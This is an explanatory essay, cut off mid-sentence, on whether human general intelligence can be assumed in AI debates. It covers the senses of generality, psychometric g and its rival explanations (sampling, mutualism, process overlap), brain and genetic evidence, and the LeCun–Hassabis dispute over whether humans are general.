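# Can human general intelligence be taken as given in arguments about AI?

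## What does "general intelligence" mean, and where do arguments about AI assume it?

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem. People are the standard example, since the same person can hold a conversation, plan a journey, keep accounts and learn a new trade at forty. Psychologists have tried to measure this ability for more than a century, and some AI researchers want to build a machine that has it. People arguing about what AI can or will do often start from the premise that humans have general intelligence, then ask whether machines have it or ever could. The phrase has several meanings, so although the premise seems too obvious to argue about, good evidence that people have general intelligence in one sense may be no evidence that they have it in another.

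These arguments are now mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and often from images and other data. Researchers score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and sometimes give people the same tasks for comparison.

### Four senses

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They thought that many of these made the same point in different words, and they condensed them into their own definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." That seems fair for much of the list, but some entries differ in more than wording. Four of them correspond roughly to different senses of general intelligence. Masum's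 "doing well at a broad range of tasks" describes breadth, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen's "a general factor that runs through all types of performance" describes g. Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity" describes general learning ability, and Voss's definition, which includes "the ability to learn anything," describes universality. A person, a machine or a whole population could fit one of these definitions but not another.

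Breadth is one individual's competence, at one time, at many different kinds of task. It can be tested by setting that individual many varied tasks, but it is hard to decide how difficult they should be, since everyone fails at something. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two imaginary agents who each take six tests of four questions and average 0.625. Agent A looks broader because it scores above zero on every test, while agent B scores zero on two. But B answers the easy questions consistently and fails only as they get harder, whereas A misses questions at every level of difficulty and gets every question in one subject area wrong. The researchers consider B more general because they define generality as covering all kinds of task up to some level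 of difficulty.

Breadth is therefore separate from level of skill. The journalist George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate.

The sense called g, short for general factor, comes from the study of test scores. Scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, so people who score highly on verbal tests also tend to score highly on spatial and numerical ones. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern, now called the positive manifold, at the start of the twentieth century. To extract g, psychologists give a large group of people a varied set of tests and look for the single dimension that accounts for most of the variation in their scores. A person's g is their position on that dimension. The choice of tests has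 little effect on g. If the same people take two different and diverse sets, the two resulting g factors correlate highly, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

"Intelligence is what the tests test," the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. Boring meant this as a starting point, a deliberately narrow definition to use until further research justified a wider one, and regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word, because the everyday meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. The public had already confused the two meanings when US Army testers reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. People took this to mean that they were living in a nation of fourteen-year-olds, but it meant only that scores on these tests stop rising at about that age. Boring pointed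 out that knowledge and skill presumably go on growing throughout adult life.

General learning ability is the capacity to acquire new skills in unfamiliar areas. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the "potential" view of general intelligence and point out that it needs a different kind of test from breadth. An examiner can test breadth by setting a wide range of tasks, without asking how people acquired the skills. To test learning ability, the examiner has to control what people learn during the test and observe their progress.

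Universality is the ability to compute or learn anything computable, given unlimited time, memory and data. The idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who described simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A Turing machine is universal if it can do whatever any other Turing machine can do, given a coded description of that other machine. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that Turing would have extended the concept from computation to intelligence. A universal machine generally runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, and speed is presumably part of intelligence.

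### Cases where the senses separate

If everyone in a town were an exact copy of one capable adult who could cook, argue, do accounts and pick up Portuguese, they would all have breadth and general learning ability. If they all took a set of mental tests, then, luck aside, everyone would get the same score on any given test. A correlation between two tests measures whether people who score above average on one tend to score above average on the other, and nobody in this town would be above average on either. (The correlation would be undefined, because its formula divides by the spread of the scores, which is zero.) There would be no positive manifold and therefore no g, even though everyone would be as capable as the adult they were copied from.

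Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, argue that g, the general factor of intelligence, is a source of differences between people and could not be a mechanism inside any one of them. They quote Jensen, one of the main theorists of g, as saying that nobody could have discovered it by studying a single person. They compare g to birth weight. Everyone has a birth weight, and differences in it may help explain differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival, but it would be a mistake to look for a birth-weight module in the body. Similarly, everyone has some level of g, but it does not follow that g is a problem-solving organ in the head.

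A group can also have a g when its members have little breadth and aren't universal. If each toy robot in a batch can do only three trivial things, and the better-made robots do all three better, the batch has a positive manifold and a g. A roomful of identical universal computers, by contrast, has no g, for the same reason as the town.

Breadth and general learning ability usually go together in people, who get most of their skills by learning. Brain damage can separate them. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., to try to control severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds but could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, as *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* recounts. Yet *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives Molaison's IQ as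 116 at the age of 44 and 112 at 71–72, on a scale where the average is 100. Molaison did well on the sort of test from which psychologists calculate g, and kept the general knowledge of earlier years, but had lost much of the capacity to add to it. Molaison could still learn new motor skills and gradually formed a mental map of the house, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*. A healthy infant is the reverse case, with hardly any competence but a great capacity to acquire it.

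The clearest example of universality on its own is a very simple computer called Rule 110, which Neary and Woods (2011) describe in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*. It is an endless row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step all the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. If the three old values read 000, 100 or 111, the new value is 0; otherwise it is 1. Mathematicians have proved that this machine is universal, provided that the starting row has a suitable pattern repeating endlessly on either side.

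By itself, Rule 110 cannot do sums, play draughts or recognise a face, and it does not get better with practice, because the rule never changes. To make it add two numbers, someone has to translate the numbers and a procedure for addition into a starting row of 0s and 1s, run it for a very large number of steps, and translate the outcome back, so all the skill is in the translation. The original proof that Rule 110 is universal relied on a method that made it exponentially slower than the computer it was simulating. Neary and Woods later found a much faster method, but Rule 110 was already universal, since universality sets no limit on time.

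Broad skill and fast learning don't imply universality either. A creature could quickly master a thousand trades and still be unable to learn some computable pattern, no matter how much time or how many examples it had.

### "Artificial general intelligence" and the human standard

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about future weapons. Gubrud used the phrase for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed."

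The phrase did not catch on then. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful AI with broad, human-level abilities, and asked friends for a better title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says one advantage of the term is that it recalls the g of psychology. This is slightly odd, because the book was about machines with broad abilities, and g is calculated from differences between individuals, so it can't be calculated for a single machine or person. The name has therefore mixed two senses of general intelligence almost from the beginning. Goertzel also concedes that "general" is a problematic word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

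Humans became the standard for AGI for practical reasons as much as theoretical ones. Gubrud wanted to know what would happen once armies and factories could do without people, so the natural test was whether a machine could take a person's place. Employers care about much the same thing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who thought that a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to do "the tasks for which humans get paid." The human level is also comparatively easy to recognise. Goertzel (2014) observed that there are fairly straightforward tests of whether a machine has reached it, such as the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, or having a robot graduate from school. Measures of partial progress are far more contentious.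 People are also the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone in the debate accepts.

None of this makes the human level a natural boundary, and Goertzel told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point." Musser writes that the meaning of AGI has since shifted, and many people now use the term for machines that far surpass us or are conscious. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser writes that by some older definitions AGI had already arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

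### Arguments that start from the premise

Some people argue that machines can have general intelligence because the human brain is a physical object and has it, so engineers should in principle be able to build another object that does.

The parity argument, which is about present-day AI, holds that we credit other people with general intelligence based on what they say and do, and that we should credit AI with it on the same evidence. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, quoted by Daily Nous, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues use this argument to conclude that LLMs already have general intelligence. They explicitly assume that humans have it.

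Other writers treat the human level as a point that AI will pass on the way to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Gubrud thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because the machine would not get tired, its components would send signals a million times faster than neurons do, and manufacturers could copy it without schooling each copy for twenty years.

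Others think machines will never match us because human general intelligence depends on something machines cannot have. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, described a version of this view without endorsing it, in which LLMs cannot attain general intelligence even in principle if it requires forming new goals in novel situations and pursuing them adaptively.

Some sceptics of a different kind also accept the premise. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) doubts that general intelligence is much of an advantage over evolutionary time, but still takes *Homo sapiens* as the model case of it.

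Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject the premise that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we seem general to ourselves because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagrees, arguing that a brain could learn anything computable.

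## Do human test scores reveal one general ability?

In 1904 Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English, mathematics and music with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Every pair of measures correlated positively. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations ranged from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for music and pitch. Surprisingly, the children's sense of pitch correlated more strongly with their results in classics (0.66) than with their results in music. Psychologists have since found the same pattern of positive correlations, called the positive manifold, in adults as well as children, and on tests unlike schoolwork.

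Spearman thought that a single general ability, g, produced the pattern of correlations between subjects. In his theory, each score is the sum of g, an ability specific to that subject, and random error. The specific abilities are unrelated, so only g connects scores in different subjects. If this is right, then for any four tests, the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4 should equal the correlation between tests 1 and 4 times the correlation between tests 2 and 3. For classics, French, English and mathematics, in that order, Spearman's figures give products of 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close.

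The rule failed on larger and more varied sets of tests, because some pairs of tests correlate much more strongly than a shared g alone can explain. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, writing in Cato Unbound (2007), points out that Spearman invented factor analysis to find out whether one dimension could explain the correlations, and that one dimension never could. Hardly anyone now defends the original theory, but a weaker version survives, in which one factor accounts for much of the correlation between tests and several narrower factors account for the rest.

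### Extracting a general factor

Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Test 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Rescaling the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 makes the total variance 4. Principal component analysis, the simplest way to extract a general factor, finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at ½ each. The sixteen numbers in the table add up to 10, and the variance of the weighted sum is a quarter of that, or 2.5.

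Mathematicians call this number the first eigenvalue of the table. When all the correlations are equal, it is the sum of any row, which here is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. One component therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%, and the other three account for 12.5% each. If the tests had not correlated at all, each component would have accounted for 25%.

Factor analysis proper gives a slightly different answer because it first excludes the variance unique to each test. It gives every test a loading, which is the test's correlation with g. If g is all that two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings. With correlations of 0.5, each loading is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, and g accounts for half the variance of each test. Published figures for g's share of the variance depend partly on which method the researchers used. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise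 and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the share for real test batteries at 40–60%.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that this result is not impressive at all. A theorem of matrix algebra guarantees that if all the correlations in a table are positive, one component will account for more variance than any other and every test will load positively on it. The theorem doesn't determine how much variance, so Shalizi made up a thousand tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, with no causes behind them. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance. He also ran the analysis on data about car models and got a leading factor that rose with price, weight, length and horsepower and fell with fuel economy. This factor amounted to the size of the car, which was a handy summary of the figures but didn't explain what makes cars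 work.

Extracting g from test scores adds no evidence beyond the correlations between them. If anything needs explaining, it is why those correlations are all positive.

### How far the pattern holds

Shalizi suspects that psychologists made the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among intelligence tests, inevitable by accepting a new test only if it correlates with the old ones. The main reply, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard (2013), lists tests whose designers had no interest in g or were trying to get away from it.

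The makers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded g as a statistical artefact and wanted to measure nine separate abilities. All 29 subtests still correlated positively with one another, though some correlations were very weak (the lowest was 0.046). When the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed the scores, g accounted for 59% of the variance that the subtests had in common, more than the nine intended abilities combined. Another battery, the Cognitive Assessment System, was based on a theory of four distinct mental processes, but researchers could not distinguish its g from that of the Woodcock-Johnson.

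J. P. Guilford, who thought there were as many as 160 separate abilities, reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between diverse tests were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested university students, whose range of ability is narrow because universities select for it, and a narrow range weakens correlations. After a later researcher corrected for this and similar problems, all the correlations were positive.

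The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised tasks to trace how children's thinking develops, with no thought of ranking them. When researchers gave 27 of these tasks to 150 children, they found a general factor there too, with loadings from 0.32 to 0.80, and it went closely with IQ. (The sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which would have inflated the figures somewhat.)

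I think Dalliard has the better of this exchange.

The positive manifold is a fact about people, not a result of psychologists picking convenient tests. But Dalliard sets aside skills such as dancing and athletics as having little intellectual content, so the finding covers only what psychologists count as mental tests, not everything people can do.

Carroll's 1993 survey reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores and arranged human abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span. The middle layer contains a handful of broad ones, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has already learned), and the top layer is g. Psychologists later merged this scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC theory, which some AI researchers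 have since used to define AGI. The merger obscured a disagreement, because Cattell and Horn's version had no g above the broad abilities.

If g is more than an average of whichever tests a psychologist happens to choose, different batteries should yield the same g. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested this on 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their relatives and spouses. Everyone took three batteries by different designers, with 42 tests in total, ranging from mental arithmetic and vocabulary to spotting hidden shapes and thinking up new uses for objects. The g factors extracted separately from each battery correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, and a model with one g for all three batteries fitted about as well as a model with three. A later study with five batteries gave much the same result.

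These near-perfect figures are for estimates of g that exclude measurement error and everything specific to single tests. People's total scores on different IQ tests typically correlate at around 0.8, according to Dalliard. Johnson and colleagues also stress that g accounts for only about half of the variability in mental ability, and that much of the other half is real and measurable. The tests' loadings on g ranged from 0.85 for working out family relationships from a pedigree chart to 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots.

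Most of this research is on Western populations. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) uses existing test data from non-Western, non-industrialised countries to examine whether g is a product of Western culture or schooling. The data covered 97 samples and 50,103 people, according to RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), an account by one of the two researchers on a test company's website. The first analysis found a single factor in 71 samples. It found several factors in the other 26, and in 23 of those, analysing the factors themselves produced a g. On average, the first factor accounted for almost half the variance, much as in Western samples, the British Psychological Society (BPS) reported.

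The 71 are better evidence than the 23, because positive correlations between factors guarantee a higher factor, just as positive correlations between tests do. More recent data support the same conclusion. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive and large. These results can't be used to rank countries. In notes on the annotation site Hypothesis, Warne calls it "absolutely essential" to understand that comparing groups requires separate evidence that the test items work the same way in each group.

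Scores on g also predict how people do outside the test room. Dalliard cites a British study by Ian Deary and colleagues, who compared g at age 11 with school examination results about five years later. Differences in g accounted for about 59% of the differences between pupils in mathematics, 40–50% in English and foreign languages, and 18% in art and design. Once the researchers had allowed for g, verbal ability added only 2.2% on average. In US Air Force studies from the 1990s, g was the best predictor of performance in training and on the job in every specialty, and tests tailored to the specialty added little. Shalizi accepts that IQ scores help predict grades and salaries, but thinks they do so much less well than enthusiasts claim. He also points out that a score can predict success without measuring any one thing, since a composite of IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably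 predict it even better.

### What could make the correlations positive?

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that would cause those correlations. Psychometric g is about as well established as anything in psychology, but several different causes could produce the correlations.

The traditional view is that there is one cause inside the head. Spearman called it mental energy, and Arthur Jensen thought it was the speed or efficiency of the brain. Dalliard quotes Jensen's analogy of two electric motors that do different jobs but run off the same battery. As the battery runs down, both slow together, so their performance correlates perfectly even though the motors share no parts.

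A common cause could also be outside the brain. Shalizi imagines that verbal, spatial and problem-solving abilities sit in separate parts of the brain and depend on separate genes, and that training one does not improve the others. They could still correlate, because good nutrition, health and schooling tend to improve all of them. The general factor would then measure the quality of a person's upbringing.

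The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that test scores can correlate without a common cause. In a simple version of his model, the mind contains 1,000 small elements that vary independently from person to person. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those 500. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500. Any two tests share about half their elements, and these 250 or so are the only source of covariance, so the correlation is about 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5.

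Four such tests produce the same correlations as before, so the first eigenvalue is again 2.5 and the first component again carries 62.5% of the variance. But we know there is no general ability here, because the example contains only independent elements. Only about 62 of the 1,000 elements take part in all four tests. With ten tests, only one element on average would take part in all of them, and any two tests would still correlate at 0.5.

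Shalizi simulated a less tidy version, in which 11 tests drew on varying numbers of 2,766 independent abilities. In the first run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the results passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. Over a thousand runs, the average share was 29%. Shalizi does not believe that minds work like this, and notes that real test batteries, unlike the model, fail the one-factor test. Shalizi meant the simulation only to show that a strong general factor is no evidence of a general cause.

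Different test batteries can give the same g factor even if g is only a mixture of whatever elements they happen to sample. Dalliard objects that such a mixture should differ between batteries, whereas Johnson and colleagues found the same g factor in each. But if the tests in two four-test batteries each draw at random on Thomson's 1,000 elements, tests correlate at 0.5 across the batteries just as they do within them. People's totals on the two batteries then correlate at 0.8, and the g factors correlate perfectly once the analysis removes what is specific to each test. Identical g factors therefore show that the batteries measure the same thing, which could be a single ability or a mixture of a thousand elements.

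Jensen's objections, which Dalliard quotes, are a bigger problem for Thomson's theory. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must draw on many of the same elements, yet these two tests correlate less than vocabulary does with arranging coloured blocks. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare another that normally correlates with it. For example, surgery left Henry Molaison almost unable to form new memories, but his IQ stayed above average. If two abilities correlate because they share many elements, damage to one should harm the other.

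Dalliard concedes that sampling would be an alternative account of g rather than a refutation of it. A commenter on LessWrong's *g a statistical myth* concluded that Shalizi and Dalliard were talking past each other, which seems right. Shalizi argues that the correlations don't reveal a single cause, while Dalliard argues that they yield a useful scale whether or not a single cause exists.

### Mutualism and process overlap

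In Thomson's model the tests overlap but the abilities never affect one another. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help one another grow. Their theory, mutualism, borrows its equations from ecology, where the growth of one species can help another. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations and so gets better at reasoning, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. According to the theory, abilities that start out unrelated become correlated as they grow.

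The coupling can be quite weak. Suppose that four abilities have independent limits, and that each ability ends up at its own limit plus 0.16 times the final level of each of the other three. A high limit in one ability then slightly raises the other three, which raise each other and the first. This nearly doubles the differences between people's totals and shrinks the differences between one person's abilities by about 14%. Every pair of abilities then correlates at 0.5, which gives the same table as in the first example for a third time.

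Mutualism predicts that being better at one skill helps people improve at others, which researchers can test by following people over time. Kievit and colleagues did this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, and 566 of them took the tests again about a year and a half later. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning improved more at vocabulary. A mutualism model accounted for the changes better than a model in which a general factor drives both. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same in 227 children aged six to eight in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019).

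This is the most direct evidence for any of the theories, because it concerns change within people as well as differences between them. But it is observational and covers only two abilities. Training studies give less support to the idea that abilities help one another grow. According to a 2013 review that Dalliard cites, working-memory training produced short-term gains in the skills people practised and no gains in other abilities. If abilities help one another grow, we would expect some of the benefit to spread, although a weak effect that operates over years of childhood might not be visible after a few weeks of exercises.

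Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived Thomson's idea in 2016 in a more psychologically realistic form. In their process overlap theory, each test item requires several mental processes. Some belong to one domain, such as language or spatial thinking. Others are executive processes that serve many domains, such as keeping information in mind, updating it, and suppressing distractions. Tests draw on the executive processes far more often, which is why test scores correlate. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* emphasises that no single process is necessary for every item on every test, so on this theory there is still no general ability.

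According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a strong domain-specific process can make up for a weak one in the same domain, but one executive process cannot make up for another. Someone who keeps losing track of intermediate steps will fail a hard arithmetic problem however good they are at ignoring distractions, and will fail hard verbal and spatial problems for the same reason. Executive processes therefore act as bottlenecks, which would explain why working-memory capacity correlates so strongly with fluid reasoning. That correlation is puzzling if all elements matter equally.

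### Evidence from brains and genes

If g were a single mechanism, one might hope to find it in the brain. People with larger brains do tend to score higher on g, but the correlation is only about 0.3, or 9% of the variance. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) examined the wiring between brain regions in scans of 38,824 people. Links with g were widespread but individually small. Between 73% and 85% of the 85 regions, and between 40% and 53% of the connections, had a statistically significant association with g, depending on how the wiring was measured. When all the connections were used together to predict g in people held back from the main analysis, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.26, or less than 7% of the variance.

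Researchers disagree about whether general ability (g) is related to how the brain as a whole is organised. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) analysed 831 young adults and linked g to a "small-world" layout, in which tight local clusters communicate through long-range connections. Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, reported contrary findings by a University of Michigan team, which studied 5,937 children and then 847 adults from the same research project as the 831. The team found no meaningful relationship between general ability and any measure of the whole network, including small-worldness, though the connections of particular regions were related to it. The two teams used different kinds of scan data, which may partly explain the conflicting results. An earlier analysis of four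 data sets, *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, also found no link between g and small-worldness in any of them.

These results make it unlikely that g is an organ or module in one place. They are less useful for choosing between the theories, because a general property, such as the speed of nerve signals, and thousands of separate elements would both leave traces throughout the brain.

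Brain injuries provide a different kind of evidence. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, studied 473 patients with damage to limited areas of the brain. Damage around the junction of the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, and in the white matter of the left hemisphere, was associated with lower g, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the injury. Thomson's original model would not easily explain this, because if a huge number of equally important elements were scattered evenly through the brain, injuries of the same size would do similar harm wherever they occurred. Process overlap theory can explain it more easily, since damage to a much-used process should lower many scores.

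The patient data also gave some support for separate abilities. When the researchers removed g from the scores for language, memory, speed and visuospatial skill, the maps of damage associated with each became less alike. The location of g is still uncertain. Some of the regions Sozer and colleagues identified are important for language, and many of their tests used words, so the map may partly reflect the choice of tests. Earlier studies summarised in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* pointed to different places, including the tip of the left frontal lobe.

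Genetic studies once seemed to strongly support a single cause. Dalliard quotes a 2004 review in which Robert Plomin and Frank Spinath reported genetic correlations close to 1.0 between different abilities, meaning that the same genes affect all of them. They predicted that genes associated with one ability would be associated just as strongly with the others.

A newer study, which Plomin co-authored, gives more mixed results. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) combined DNA studies of 12 tests, some with more than 300,000 participants. The average genetic correlation between tests was 0.45. A general genetic factor accounted for 46.8% of the genetic variance in the tests, and the other 53.2% was specific to individual tests.

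When the researchers removed the general factor, the average correlation fell to −0.07. An average near zero is expected after removing what the tests share, but the individual correlations varied widely. The correlation between verbal-numerical reasoning and a test of executive function went from 0.75 to −0.62. If one general factor had captured everything the tests had in common, all the remaining correlations would have been close to zero.

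Other DNA studies differ on how well a single factor fits. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (2024) found that a single factor for 12 cognitive traits scored 0.71 on a fit index where 1 is perfect, while three correlated factors scored 0.96. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* (2025) reported a single factor behind six traits. However, one of the six was intelligence, which had a loading of 0.992, so the factor was almost identical to one of the measures used to derive it.

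Even a strong genetic factor would not show that one mechanism is responsible. Shalizi points out that height and the level of fat in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is too, though the sum is meaningless. In Thomson's model, if genes influence the separate elements, g will look heritable. In mutualism, a gene that improves one ability will indirectly improve the rest.

The evidence from brains and genes suggests that test performance draws on many processes, some used much more widely than others, and probably on some general influences such as brain size and health. It counts against the simplest version of each side's view, whether a single faculty behind all the scores or a vast number of equal and independent elements. Process overlap theory describes this well, and mutualism could also be true, since abilities can both share processes and help one another grow.

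### What g can support

Psychologists can use g to rank people. Someone with a high g will probably do better than most on a test they have never taken, and an employer or a school can use that without knowing the cause. The ranking is approximate, and not only because of measurement error. Shalizi notes that even under Spearman's own theory, a person who scores well on every test might have a high g and average specific abilities, or might have an average g and happen to have high specific abilities, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

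The correlations between test scores depend on how people compare with one another, so they don't measure how much anyone can do. If everyone could answer ten more questions on every test, or ten fewer, the correlations would stay the same, and so would g. We therefore can't infer from the size of g, whether it is 40% or 60% of the variance, how many kinds of problem people can solve or how hard those problems can be.

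Borsboom and Dolan argued that g doesn't describe what goes on in one person's head either. Thomson's imaginary people produce a g without having any general ability, the reverse of the town of identical, capable adults, who have general ability but produce no g. To find out whether real people have a general ability, researchers would have to study how wide a range of things one person can learn, which a table of correlations doesn't show.

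## Could a human mind in principle learn anything?

In December 2025, two AI researchers disagreed in public about whether people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025) that there is "no such thing as general intelligence." People think of themselves as general, he said, but this is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

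According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He counted both human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) as "approximate Turing Machines." This is a confusing way to distinguish general from universal intelligence, since the ability to learn anything computable is itself a kind of universality. Hassabis seems to have meant that a universal intelligence would already do well at every problem, while a general one could eventually learn to.

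Hassabis and LeCun disagreed about human intelligence, not about the AI systems of the day. At Davos a month later, Hassabis called those systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI and LeCun said that LLMs were no path to it, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The case that people are specialised

LeCun had held this view for years. In a February 2025 talk, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized." In an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he argued for this with a thought experiment. Suppose someone cuts a baby's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and inserts a device that connects the fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order. The brain still receives all the information, but points that are neighbours in the scene now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons mostly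 connect to nearby neurons. LeCun is sure that the child's visual cortex would never learn to see as well as it would have with normal wiring.

This thought experiment is plausible and suggests that the visual cortex depends on a particular fact about the world. It is less clear that it shows a limit on the whole person. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so an engineer with recordings from the nerve could work out which fibres belong together. A list of where each fibre should go would need 20 bits per fibre, or 2.5 megabytes in all.

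Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, made the fuller case in February 2026. They think people conflate two ideas when they call humans general. One is that an average educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that human intelligence can specialise in any task, from medicine to plumbing. They object that in both cases people define generality by what humans can do and then hold humans up as the model of it.

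They answer the first idea by pointing out that the average adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Their example against the second is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is about as well adapted to chess as a human can be, yet it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess," only good for a human. LeCun explained on the podcast that strong play means searching through a huge tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory for it.

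The chess example shows a limit on how well people can do one thing, not on how many kinds of thing they can do. If generality means covering all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define it, then a person who can learn to play chess moderately well has no gap there. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is a better example of a gap, because bats do it easily and most people can hardly do it at all.

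They reply to Hassabis that they haven't confused general with universal intelligence, because they think humans have neither. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a universal computer. Even if it is, they argue, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems."

### Counting the possible problems

The "tiny sliver" comes from counting functions. A yes/no function is a rule that gives one of two answers for every possible input. If the inputs are three bits long, there are eight of them, from 000 to 111. Each can have either answer, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different functions. For inputs of n bits there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the number of functions is 2 to the power of that. For the million fibres of the optic nerve, the number of inputs is already 2 to the power of a million. (In the interview LeCun gives this as the number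 of functions, which is really 2 to the power of *that* number.)

To learn a function is to see some of its answers and predict the others. Suppose a learner has seen six of the eight answers for three-bit inputs. The answer was 0 for the four inputs that begin with 0, and 1 for 100 and 101. It looks as if the answer is always the same as the first bit, so the natural guess for the two remaining inputs, 110 and 111, is 1 both times. But four of the 256 functions fit what the learner has seen:

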